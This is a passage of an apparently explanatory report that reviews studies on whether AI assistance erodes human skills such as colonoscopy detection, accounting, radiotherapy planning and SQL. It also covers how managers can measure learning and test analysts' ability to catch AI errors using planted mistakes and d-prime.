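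The Polish endoscopists were also still using AI on some days when they were tested without it on others, whereas Pedersen and colleagues tested people after taking it away. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once the AI has gone. That could happen because people start paying attention again when they know they are on their own, or because a faded skill comes back with practice. Their experienced endoscopists had plenty of practice, averaging 174 procedures each in the final phase, and an average over that many could hide a poor first few weeks.

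Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a Japanese centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Results in examinations without AI did not decline, and endoscopists who started with high detection levels maintained them. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, calls the findings reassuring but notes that they come from a single centre and that the research team included developers of the AI system. Pedersen and colleagues add that endoscopists may improve naturally over such a long period, which could hide a loss of skill.

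The measure may also be misleading. A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that endoscopists found more large adenomas, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer, in procedures without AI than in those with it. It suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. Similarly, an analyst using AI might catch more mislabelled columns but fewer faulty joins, which would look like an improvement in a simple count of errors caught.

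### What accountants could no longer do

The case closest to office data work involves ordinary software, not AI. In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied a Finnish IT services company with almost 1,000 employees. Its accountants had used a specialised program for over a decade to handle fixed assets, such as machinery that a business keeps for years. Accountants spread the cost of such an asset over its life, which is called depreciation.

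Depreciation is complicated in Finland because a business can record one amount in its accounts and another in its tax return. Suppose it depreciates a machine by €2,000 in its accounts but by €1,500 for tax. Someone has to keep track of the €500 difference, which grows to €1,000 after a second such year. The program calculated both amounts from a few inputs and filled in the tax forms.

In 2015 the company decided to replace the program with a general accounting system that did not automate this work. The accountants now had to calculate depreciation themselves, typically in a spreadsheet, and several times they did not know how to calculate or report it. Before the change, they had trouble specifying what the new system should include because they had never noticed some of the old program's steps. The company left out a feature that it considered a luxury, not realizing that this feature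 allocated the depreciation differences. Nobody allocated them for two years, and the accountants discovered the omission only because figures in the balance sheet did not match.

An analyst who asks AI for a revenue figure is in a similar position to these accountants. The accountants supplied the inputs, and software applied rules to the numbers and produced a finished report, which they trusted without always understanding it. When something went wrong, it was because a step was missing, and people checking AI analyses also tend to overlook missing steps. The accountants lacked partly a technique and partly the knowledge that the step existed. Someone who doesn't know a step exists has no reason to look for it in an AI's work.

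In a follow-up article, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) argue that growing reliance on automation makes both workers and organisations complacent. Workers then give less attention to what the process is doing, to maintaining their competence and to assessing the output. They and their managers may both fail to notice the resulting loss of skill. On this account, complacency is a cause of atrophy, so a manager who finds either one should also look for the other.

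The accounting case is weak evidence of atrophy, though. The researchers conducted 18 interviews, but only three interviewees, two accountants and their manager, had used both systems. One accountant had lost a skill, while the other had never acquired it because they had never done the work by hand. Nobody had tested either of them before the company adopted the program. Some of the disruption came from the new system, which would have created extra work even for accountants who had kept in practice. Aalto University's *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI* describes employees who could no longer perform core accounting tasks, but the 2018 interviews support a narrower claim, because fixed assets had been a sideline for the accountant who lost the skill.

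The accountants recovered by studying the regulations, copying the old program's tax form into Excel and comparing their new calculations with its past results. They also wrote manuals, attended courses and paid the program's supplier for advice on the hardest cases. A data team could do most of this too, if it had kept reliable old queries and results to learn from.

The comparison is limited because the accounting program almost never made mistakes, so its users had little reason to check it and got little practice at doing so. An AI system that gets one query in twenty wrong gives an analyst more reason to stay alert. The analyst also gets some practice from each mistake they find and trace, but none from those they miss.

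### "My intuition is rusting"

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of people who plan radiation treatment for cancer at a North American hospital system. A commercial AI tool generated an initial plan for the radiation dose, and staff reviewed and adjusted it. The 42 participants included doctors, physicists, administrators and dosimetrists, the specialists who design the plans. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and observed 52 sessions in which participants thought aloud while working.

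The tool did well on the usual measures, making planning 15% faster and the plans slightly better. But after a few months, some staff became uneasy. A senior doctor said "My intuition is rusting" and explained that faulty plans now set off an inner alarm less often. Ehsan and colleagues call this gradual dulling of expert judgement "intuition rust". A physicist said that the AI's suggestions were all starting to look right, even when they weren't perfect.

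These remarks are especially relevant to validation because they concern the ability to check, but they record only how people felt about their judgement. The researchers did not test how many faulty plans staff caught before and after the AI arrived. Staff may have sensed problems less often because their judgement had weakened or because there were fewer faults to notice, and the plans had in fact improved. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reported in June 2026 that 77% of physicians in a survey of US health-care workers were also concerned about losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

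The researchers also found that one dosimetrist, who normally made three or four candidate plans by hand, often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's plan. The dosimetrist said it was tempting to accept the AI's version. No errors followed. This looks like complacency rather than lost skill, since the dosimetrist could apparently still have made the other plans, but someone who stops making them also gets less practice.

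Staff tended to trust the AI with routine plans, but a senior doctor ignored its plan for a patient with unusual anatomy. Less experienced staff sometimes had a false sense of security even with complex cases.

By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists said that they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand. During a workshop, the researchers asked a couple of dosimetrists to create a plan without AI. They succeeded but took longer than they once had. This was the closest the study came to testing unassisted performance, but Ehsan and colleagues call it informal, report no timed baseline, and had no comparison group. During the year, they also added a feature to the tool that showed who had made each decision and why, to help staff judge when to rely on the AI. The study therefore doesn't show what happens when an employer introduces AI without intervening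 further.

### Which skills fade first

People may lose some parts of a job sooner than others. According to Margondai and colleagues, a 2014 study of airline pilots by Casner and colleagues found that automation left manual control largely intact but weakened pilots' ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. The pilots' minds also wandered more. Manual skill may decline too. Budzyń and colleagues, in their reply, cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that excessive automation has diminished it. To tell when a weakness in diagnosing failures began, researchers would need an earlier test of the same pilots.

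Writing a familiar query is an analyst's closest equivalent of manual control. Keeping track of the situation means knowing how the tables relate and whether the meaning of a column has recently changed. Diagnosing a failure means working out why a query returns 250 when the ledger shows 230. Deciding what to do next includes choosing which rows to count or which customer groups to compare.

If analysts lose skills in the same order as pilots, an employer could easily test the wrong one. After a year of using AI, an analyst might still write a correct join in two minutes and conclude that they have lost no skill. But the same analyst might take much longer than before to find out why somebody else's join doubled the reported revenue, and checking AI output depends more on finding such faults than on writing queries.

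### How far this applies to SQL and data work

The other cases correspond to different parts of an analyst's work. An endoscopist watching a video is most like an analyst scanning a table or dashboard for something odd. In both jobs, a person can know what to look for and still miss it. But the analyst can stop, count the rows and run another query, so a lapse of attention is easier to correct if something prompts a second look.

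The accountants' difficulty is like an analyst's trouble knowing which steps a calculation needs, such as removing cancelled orders before adding up revenue. The dosimetrist who made fewer candidate plans is like an analyst who accepts the AI's first explanation for a fall in sales without trying others, a habit that could do the most damage in investigations.

None of these studies tested people on SQL before and after a period of AI use. The 6-point fall in Poland cannot be used to estimate how much an analyst's detection rate might fall, because it comes from a different task and may be partly or entirely due to changes in patients, workload or attention. The Norwegian results do not show that analysts are safe from losing skill either. Experienced endoscopists there gained nothing measurable from AI and may have kept working much as before, whereas an analyst who has AI write nearly every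 query gives up far more practice.

Evidence from software engineering, a closely related field, is inconclusive. In their review, Margondai and colleagues describe it as limited to industry usage data and self-reports, with causal evidence still pending. Older technologies offer no clear precedent either. They also note that habitual use of satellite navigation predicts a steeper decline in spatial memory over three years, while classroom studies found that calculators improved students' skills.

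A company could test directly for skill loss when it introduces AI to its data teams. It would first ask every analyst to find faults in a set of queries and explain a change in a business figure, without using AI. It would then give AI to half the teams, chosen at random, and repeat the exercise after six months and a year with new material of equal difficulty. Companies whose analysts already use AI for most queries can no longer measure how skilled those analysts were before. They could still test them now and repeat the test later, which would show whether skill is continuing to fall but not how much has already been lost.

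## Judging whether learners are acquiring the skill

A junior analyst who has used AI since their first week may have no earlier skill to lose, so their manager needs to know whether they are building any now. If AI helped produce the work they hand in, that work shows what the analyst and the AI can do together rather than how much the analyst has learned.

Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave 55 computer science students three short programming tasks. One group could use ChatGPT and the other could search the web. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the tasks and the web search group 69%. Both groups then answered ten questions about what they had just done, without seeing their code. The ChatGPT group scored 41% and the web search group 53%, and two days later the scores were 39% and 52%. Anyone who marked only the code would have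 thought the ChatGPT group had learned more. The questions tested recall, so they don't show which group would write better code next time.

Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well someone does a task while practising it, from learning, which is a change that lasts. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, applies this distinction to AI. If *K*₀ is someone's unassisted performance before a period of AI use and *K*₁ is their unassisted performance afterwards, what they have learned is:

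Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀

The formula doesn't include the quality of the work learners produced with AI between the two tests. A junior who scores 20% on a test without AI in January and 60% on an equally hard one in June has gained 40 percentage points, regardless of how good their reports were that spring. Most juniors improve in six months anyway, so showing whether AI helped or hindered them still requires a comparison group.

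### Engineers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for running several tasks at once. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, describes them as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. None had used Trio before, so even the experienced programmers were learners in this study.

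The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. In one, they had to write a timer that printed every passing second while other parts of the program ran. Everyone could read the instructions and search the web. A randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the whole solution if they asked. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on finding faults, reading code and understanding concepts, without using AI.

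According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large (p = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average. That difference could easily be chance, although four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task and nobody with AI did.

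The gap was widest on debugging questions, which ask what is wrong with a piece of code, and narrowest on questions about reading code. Someone checking an AI's query is also debugging. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI got better at debugging by making more mistakes. The typical person in that group ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and some of those errors were hard to fix without understanding how Trio works. But the researchers had not planned to compare question types, so the debugging result is less certain than the overall gap.

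The programmers took the quiz right after the tasks and were not tested again. They also had little reason to learn Trio, since they were paid a flat fee and told to work as fast as they could. Some people in the AI group said afterwards that they had been "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention. A junior analyst with a queue of requests may have a similar incentive to put speed ahead of learning.

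The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts that people learn less when AI does the work but doubts that AI saved so little time in the experiment. About half of the AI group retyped the AI's code instead of pasting it. Without those people, Goedecke calculates, the AI users were 25% faster, so the experiment is weak evidence that AI doesn't save time. Retyping didn't help people learn either, because they scored about the same as those who pasted.

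Goedecke also argues that someone who learns less from each task might still learn more overall by doing more tasks. If the quiz scores of 50% and 67% reflect how much people learned from each task, those using AI learned about 75% as much and would have to do a third more tasks to catch up. But finishing in 23 minutes instead of 25 leaves time for only about 9% more, and even a 25% time saving would only let them break even. Doing more tasks is also unlikely to teach debugging if the AI does all the debugging.

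### Delegating the work or asking about it

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
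| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write all the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the people who had no AI. The 12 in the last three rows averaged about 33%. These averages alone don't establish that AI does no harm as long as people ask it to explain things.

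The experiment can't show that the way participants used the AI affected their quiz scores, because they chose for themselves how to use it. Someone who already understood libraries similar to Trio could ask a good conceptual question, while someone who was lost may have seen no option but to paste in one error message after another. The first person would probably have scored higher however they used the AI, or without it. People who were more interested in Trio may also have both asked more questions and remembered more of the answers. The groups were very small too, and Anthropic says that the analysis draws no causal link between the patterns of use and the scores.

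The people in the last row, who kept asking the AI whether their code was right, took the longest and scored the lowest. Their habit looks diligent, and a manager who saw only that a junior had everything checked might be reassured.

### When people learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got the opposite result. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. About half the students, chosen at random, could use AI, and around two thirds of those did. Everyone then took a short test without AI. Students without AI access got 56% of the questions right, and access to AI raised this by about 7 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations), enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile.

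A week later, the students took another test without AI. The AI group was still ahead by 0.21 standard deviations, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Cheating may explain part of the AI group's gain on the first test, because more students in that group admitted to cheating on it. Leaving them out reduces that gain to 0.15. Nobody appears to have cheated on the second test.

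Contractor and Reyes also compared styles of use. Graders rated the first essays of students who had AI write for them 1.5 standard deviations above the essays of students without AI. When they wrote a new essay on the same topic a week later without AI, they did no better than the students who had never had it. Students who had used AI mainly for explanations kept a small lead on the test. But these students also chose their own style, and only about half a dozen relied purely on AI to do the work.

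Several differences could explain why the students gained from AI and the programmers didn't. The students knew their main task was to learn, and each correct answer earned them a ticket in a prize draw. Most also used the full 35 minutes whether or not they had AI, and those with AI spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. In an ordinary job, a junior analyst who finishes a query early is more likely to get another request than time to read about joins. The students were also learning facts, which people can pick up from a good explanation, while learning to debug probably takes practice. For these reasons, the experiment with programmers seems closer to an analyst's work.

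Still, other experiments support the students' result. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 of them and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations on tests taken without AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. But many experiments in this field use tools designed for teaching, and an analyst's AI system usually isn't designed for that.

The best evidence from a real workplace is also encouraging. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large company that gradually introduced an AI assistant, which suggested replies during chats with customers. Agents resolved 15% more problems per hour with the assistant, and those with two months' experience who used it did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it.

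The assistant sometimes stopped working without warning, which tested how well agents could work without it. During these outages, they remained more productive than they had been before the company introduced AI. The gains were largest among agents who had used the assistant longer and followed its suggestions more closely.

This may not contradict the idea that people learn little when they accept what AI gives them, because a support agent reads each suggestion, decides whether to send it, sees how the customer responds, and can use the same reply next time. An analyst who asks for a revenue figure and gets only a number has nothing similar to learn from, though reading the query behind the number would help. Resolving chats quickly is also a different skill from noticing that a suggestion is wrong, so the outages provide little evidence of how well agents could check the assistant.

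An average can also hide large differences between people. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues in which patent lawyers used AI to draft documents. In a later task without AI, the senior lawyers who had used it outperformed those who hadn't. The junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average than those who hadn't, but their scores were more often either good or poor. The researchers think AI helped some juniors learn faster while others let it replace their learning. If they are right, a manager has to assess each junior separately rather than rely on the average effect of AI.

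### Giving up sooner without AI

People may do worse without AI because they stop trying, even if they know how to do the task. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, either alone or with an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had been using AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for people who had worked alone throughout.

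The difference in problems solved is 0.45 standard deviations, which is probably an overestimate. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems or failed an attention check. This removed 43 people from the group without AI but only six from the AI group, probably because the assistant helped weaker participants get past the threshold. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a test that everyone took before the AI was available. The AI group then solved 71% of the final problems and the other group 77%, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. Fan gives the effect in this research as about 0.42, but the second, better-controlled fractions experiment supports about half that.

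Most of these adults could already do simple fractions, so the experiments are better evidence about effort than about failure to acquire a skill. Their pay didn't depend on correct answers, and the researchers tested them only minutes after taking the AI away. A junior analyst who does badly on the first day without AI may likewise be discouraged or annoyed, so a second attempt a few days later would be a fairer test.

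People in the second experiment also reported how they had used the assistant. Those who mostly asked it for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the people who never had AI. The groups had done about equally well in the first test, which makes it less likely that the hint-seekers were better at fractions to begin with. But that test had only three easy questions and couldn't show who was more willing to work at a hard one.

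These experiments on fractions each lasted about a quarter of an hour, whereas Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao looked for signs of AI use in how people practised. Someone who has AI write solutions is likely to get more of them right first time and to make fewer quick attempts at fixing them.

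After the release of ChatGPT, users with stronger signs improved more slowly. Each increase of one standard deviation in these signs was associated with gaining about 18 fewer rating points, or roughly 6% of the average gain. There was no clear link among users who had also qualified for two elite contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. Among those who started in the AI era and reached one of the contests, users whose signs had increased more beforehand tended to have somewhat higher team scores. Yao suggests that people who let AI replace their practice tend not to qualify, while those who qualify use it to support their practice.

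The study is weaker evidence than an experiment. Good programmers also solve problems at the first attempt, and Codeforces doesn't supervise its contests, so AI may have inflated some of the ratings. But the study illustrates how two people can have nearly the same record of successful work while only one is learning, which makes learning hard for managers to judge.

### Hints instead of answers

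To test whether asking AI for answers causes people to learn less, researchers have to assign how people use it instead of letting them choose. Bastani and colleagues did this with about 1,000 high-school mathematics pupils in Turkey, as Fan reports. Some pupils practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot that gave answers. They did 48% better on the practice problems than pupils without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. Other pupils used the same model with instructions to give teacher-designed hints. They did 127% better in practice and showed no detectable loss in the exam.

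The researchers assigned the tools at random, so differences between the pupils are unlikely to explain the results. The design of the tool therefore affected how much pupils learned. But even the hints, which improved performance in practice by 127%, produced no detectable gain in the unassisted exam. This is a strong reason not to judge learners by what they produce with AI.

Other experiments have mostly had similar results. Contractor and Reyes found six, including this one, in which researchers steered learners towards different ways of using the same AI tool. In four of the six, steering learners to work with the AI instead of having it do the work raised their later test scores, by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. In one of the other two, written advice persuaded students to paste fewer questions into the AI but did not improve their exam scores. A manager who only sends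 out written guidance might get the same result.

Holding back too much help can also fail. Fan describes a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues in which some of the 329 students received direct feedback on their work and others received only prompts to reflect on it. The odds that a student revised their work were about three times as high with direct feedback. Beginners who got only the prompts often didn't know what to do with them. In another trial that Fan describes, Kumar and colleagues had people practise responding with empathy while an AI assessed each attempt. Their skill improved by 0.98 standard deviations, a very large gain, though responding with empathy is a very different skill from writing SQL.

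These results suggest that a junior analyst should write the query first, then ask the AI which part is wrong and why, without letting it rewrite the query. If the analyst is still stuck after a reasonable effort, the AI can show the corrected join and explain it. Nobody has tested this routine on people learning SQL.

### What a manager can infer about a junior analyst

Suppose a manager reads a junior's conversations with an AI system and sees the junior asking for finished queries and forwarding the results. The manager can reasonably infer that the junior got little practice from those tasks, but not that the junior lacks the skill, because someone who already understands joins might work the same way. It is a better sign if the junior regularly asks questions such as why a query uses a left join. But this may only mean that the junior was already curious or capable, and people can read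 an explanation without taking it in.

You can tell little about whether people are learning from how often they ask AI for help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period when some of them could ask AI for help. Those who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking improved more. After accounting for that share, the researchers found no clear link between how often people asked and how much they improved. Participants chose how long to try first, so the study doesn't prove that working alone longer caused the improvement. But it suggests that managers should pay more attention to whether a junior's first message includes their own attempt than to how many messages follow.

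Speed is a little more informative. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Strömberg and colleagues of secondary-school students in China, in which the AI users who finished their homework fastest accounted for most of the loss in exam scores. AI users who spent as long on homework as students without AI got the same scores as those students. A junior analyst who suddenly finishes every task in a few minutes may therefore be learning less, though analysts also get faster as they become good at the job.

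Juniors' own reports of how much they have learned are unreliable. In the experiment at Middlebury, access to AI raised students' test scores but not their ratings of their own knowledge. Students who hadn't had AI thought it would have raised their score on the second test by about 25 percentage points, but the actual effect was about 4 points.

The manager therefore needs to test the junior without AI, on something new, at least a few days after they last worked on that kind of problem. The earlier query, which returned 250 when the shop's orders came to 230, would be a suitable test. A junior who understands joins should be able to explain that order A appears twice and order C is missing. One who has only learned that `DISTINCT` removes duplicates might change the query to add up distinct order values. That returns 150, because it removes the second A but still omits C. It would also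 count two orders with the same value only once. Asking for an explanation as well as a corrected query makes it easier to see what the junior understands.

The manager should be in the room while a learner works without AI. When Shen and Tamkin piloted their experiment online, 35% of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after explicit warnings. An employee whose manager is judging them has more at stake than those participants did, and so more reason to use it.

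One low score means little for someone who started last month, so the manager should compare it with a similar test from the junior's first week. A junior who hands most queries to AI but is improving on these tests is still learning, perhaps from reading the queries or from colleagues, and the manager has no strong reason to interfere. If the scores aren't improving, the manager could ask the junior to attempt each query before using AI, and test them again a month or two later. A junior who already does that, asks good questions and still can't find the missing order probably needs someone to teach them how joins work.

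## Measuring whether people catch AI errors

Losing SQL skill matters for validation only if less skilled analysts miss more of the AI's mistakes. That may well be true, but it needs separate evidence.

### Doing a task and checking it

An analyst writing a query has to remember the commands and put them together, while one checking a query only has to recognise that something is wrong. People can usually recognise more than they can produce. Many who would hesitate to spell "accommodation" can still see that "accomodation" looks odd. Similarly, an analyst who can no longer write a join may still spot a bad one. Conversely, a fluent query writer may check badly because they lack the patience to follow someone else's logic, or because they accept any total that looks about right.

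The two abilities share some knowledge, so they probably decline together to some extent. To measure this, a researcher could test analysts on both abilities before and after a year of AI use. If the analysts whose query writing declined most also had the largest increase in missed errors, that would suggest a connection, although boredom with the job could cause both. The researcher could then run a better experiment by giving a randomly chosen half of the analysts regular practice at writing queries and checking whether they caught more errors afterwards than the other half.

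Nobody appears to have measured whether data analysts catch AI errors. In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers who had used AI fell furthest behind those who hadn't on debugging questions, but they were learning something new rather than losing an old skill.

### What people report about their checking

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They described 936 tasks and reported thinking critically in 59% of them, for instance by comparing the output with another source. They rated their confidence on five-point scales. Each extra point of confidence in the AI was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking. The odds were about 30% higher for each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task, and confidence in their ability to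 evaluate the output had a similar association.

This only loosely fits the idea that skilled people check more. Confidence isn't the same as skill, and the researchers didn't examine the outputs, so they can't say whether people who reported more checking caught more errors. Checking less when the AI is good at a task may also be sensible. Lee and colleagues add that their analysis doesn't establish causes, and that some participants confused putting in less effort overall with thinking less critically.

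The participants' written explanations are more useful for telling complacency from lack of skill. Eighty-three people mentioned trusting or relying on the AI. Fifty-eight said they had trouble inspecting the answers, often because they didn't know the subject, and 44 mentioned a lack of time, which more SQL training wouldn't fix.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) measured performance as well as confidence. The researchers surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Each survey included four mathematics problems of increasing difficulty. People who had used ChatGPT on a problem also said whether they thought the solution was correct and whether they could prove it. On the hardest problem, 47.8% of answers were correct, but the share of people who believed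 the solution was correct was 34.6 percentage points higher. The researchers conclude that the difficult part of problem-solving is shifting from finding an answer to verifying one.

The study is too weak to show that checking ability declined. It had no comparison group and no significance tests, and participants joined and left between surveys. The gap between belief and accuracy may also be a comparison of different people, because only ChatGPT users answered the questions about belief. Above all, no task required participants to find an error. Hümmer and colleagues suggest that future studies test this with deliberately wrong AI solutions.

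People's ratings of AI outputs alone don't show how often they catch errors either. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), software engineering students rated 82.2% of 962 AI outputs as perfect and only five as seriously wrong. Calculating a detection rate also requires an independent record of which outputs were wrong.

### Judging news after using AI

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) tested people on news items that the researchers knew to be real or fake. They recruited 105 people, of whom 67 completed the study and passed its attention checks. In three sessions over four weeks, participants judged whether four items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an older model, and finally judged new items alone.

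Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But when participants judged new items straight afterwards, they did 15.3 points worse in week 4 than in week 0. Almost all of the decline was on fake items, where accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items barely changed. This suggests that participants had become worse at telling fake items from real ones and not just more trusting, since more trust would also have led them to wrongly flag fewer real items.

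The participants may not have lost a lasting skill, though. If they had, they should have started each session almost as badly as they finished the last one. Accuracy at the start of a session fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or fatigue explains at least part of the larger decline. The study had no group that did the task without AI, so it can't separate the effect of the chatbot from boredom with a repeated exercise.

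The participants were also checking news items rather than the AI's own work. The researchers had tested the AI and removed the items it misjudged, so participants had little reason to practise doubting it. Over the month, 18 of the 67 became more convinced that the AI was teaching them something, although the group as a whole did worse when working alone.

### Experts and novices facing wrong AI answers

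Experiments in medicine come closer to measuring how well people check AI, because researchers deliberately gave doctors wrong AI advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents (doctors training as specialists) written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Each case had two versions, one with a sound estimate and one with an estimate that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points, and each resident saw only one version of each case.

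The ten early-stage residents chose the correct next step, such as a biopsy, in 77.3% of cases when the AI was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. The ten advanced residents, who had all completed specialist training in breast imaging, scored 90.7% and 89.3%. The residents with more training were therefore much better at resisting wrong answers. But the study didn't test either group without AI, so it doesn't show how well they would have done alone. The early-stage residents classified only 44% of the cancer cases correctly even when the AI was right, which suggests that many lacked the skill to begin with.

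*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience gave less protection. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experience | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
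| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost identically when the AI was right. A manager who looks only at the quality of finished work could therefore miss a large difference in checking ability, especially if the AI is rarely wrong. The very experienced radiologists did far worse than the advanced residents in Atman's study. The radiologists may have trusted the system more after ten correct suggestions, or the residents' task may have been easier because the wrong estimates were so far off.

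The gap is smaller when people know they are looking for mistakes in a text. According to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, Gertz and colleagues inserted errors such as omissions and left-right confusions into 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of them, and less senior radiologists and residents caught 80.0%. Careful reading is enough to catch some of these errors, but catching errors in programming may depend more on expertise. In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), expert programmers often recognised made-up answers from GPT-4o mini, a small older model, while novices were at serious risk of being misled.

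Together, these experiments make it likely that skill helps people catch AI errors. But they compare different people, and an analyst whose SQL has faded after ten years isn't in the same position as a beginner. We still don't know how much the detection rate falls as an existing skill fades.

### Building a test with planted errors

A company can measure this itself with planted errors, known mistakes put into outputs to see whether a checker finds them. For example, it could shuffle together 20 correct and 20 wrong AI-written queries, each with its results. An analyst then reviews them like any other work, approving each one or saying what is wrong with it.

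The explanation matters because people sometimes flag an output for a bad reason. In the study by Virk and Liu, one participant objected that the AI should have used more data for testing its model than for building it, which is the opposite of normal practice. If the output also contained a real mistake, marking the participant's answer with only a tick or cross would have counted that objection as a success.

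Measuring how often checkers flag correct work matters just as much as measuring how many errors they catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best AI reviewing system caught 71. But Litvak didn't count false alarms, so we can't tell how much sound work the system also criticised. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* shows why false alarms need to be counted. The AI model DeepSeek-R1 found 95% of the errors in a test set that had 60 errors in 100 reports. On 800 real reports, it flagged 207, and 90 of those flags were false alarms.

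The planted errors should resemble the ones the AI really makes. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used mistakes that could come from misreading the task or reasoning incompletely, and avoided obvious blunders. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) has a good model for data work. A reasonable-looking query for the number of sites in a state that hold a certain chemical returns 2 when the true answer is 213, because staff stopped filling in the location column years ago and the state now appears only at the start of each site's code.

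Some of the errors should be omissions. The seven errors that no AI system caught in Litvak's benchmark were all pieces of information that Litvak had deleted from a paper. The simplest source of realistic errors is a log of mistakes that the company's own AI system made and somebody later caught, though this leaves out the mistakes that nobody noticed.

Someone then has to confirm that each wrong output really is wrong and that a checker could discover this from the material provided. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) altered 34 scores that an AI system had given to teaching videos, but had to discard eight for reasons such as unclear expert consensus. The supposedly correct outputs need the same scrutiny, because auditors found many faulty reference answers in the SQL benchmarks.

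The company also needs a second set of 40 for the following year, because analysts may remember the first. If half the team starts with set A and the other half with set B, and they swap a year later, a difference in difficulty between the sets won't look like a change in skill.

### Detection rate, false alarm rate and sensitivity

Suppose the analyst catches 16 of the 20 wrong outputs and wrongly flags 2 of the 20 correct ones. The detection rate is 80% and the false alarm rate is 10%. A year later the analyst catches 11 and again wrongly flags 2, so the detection rate has fallen to 55% and the false alarm rate is still 10%.

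Sensitivity, written *d*′ and pronounced "d-prime", combines the two rates into one measure of how well someone tells wrong outputs from correct ones. (In medicine, "sensitivity" usually means the detection rate alone.) The idea is that every output arouses some degree of suspicion in the checker, who flags it if the suspicion passes a certain threshold. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, and *d*′ is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

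*d*′ = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

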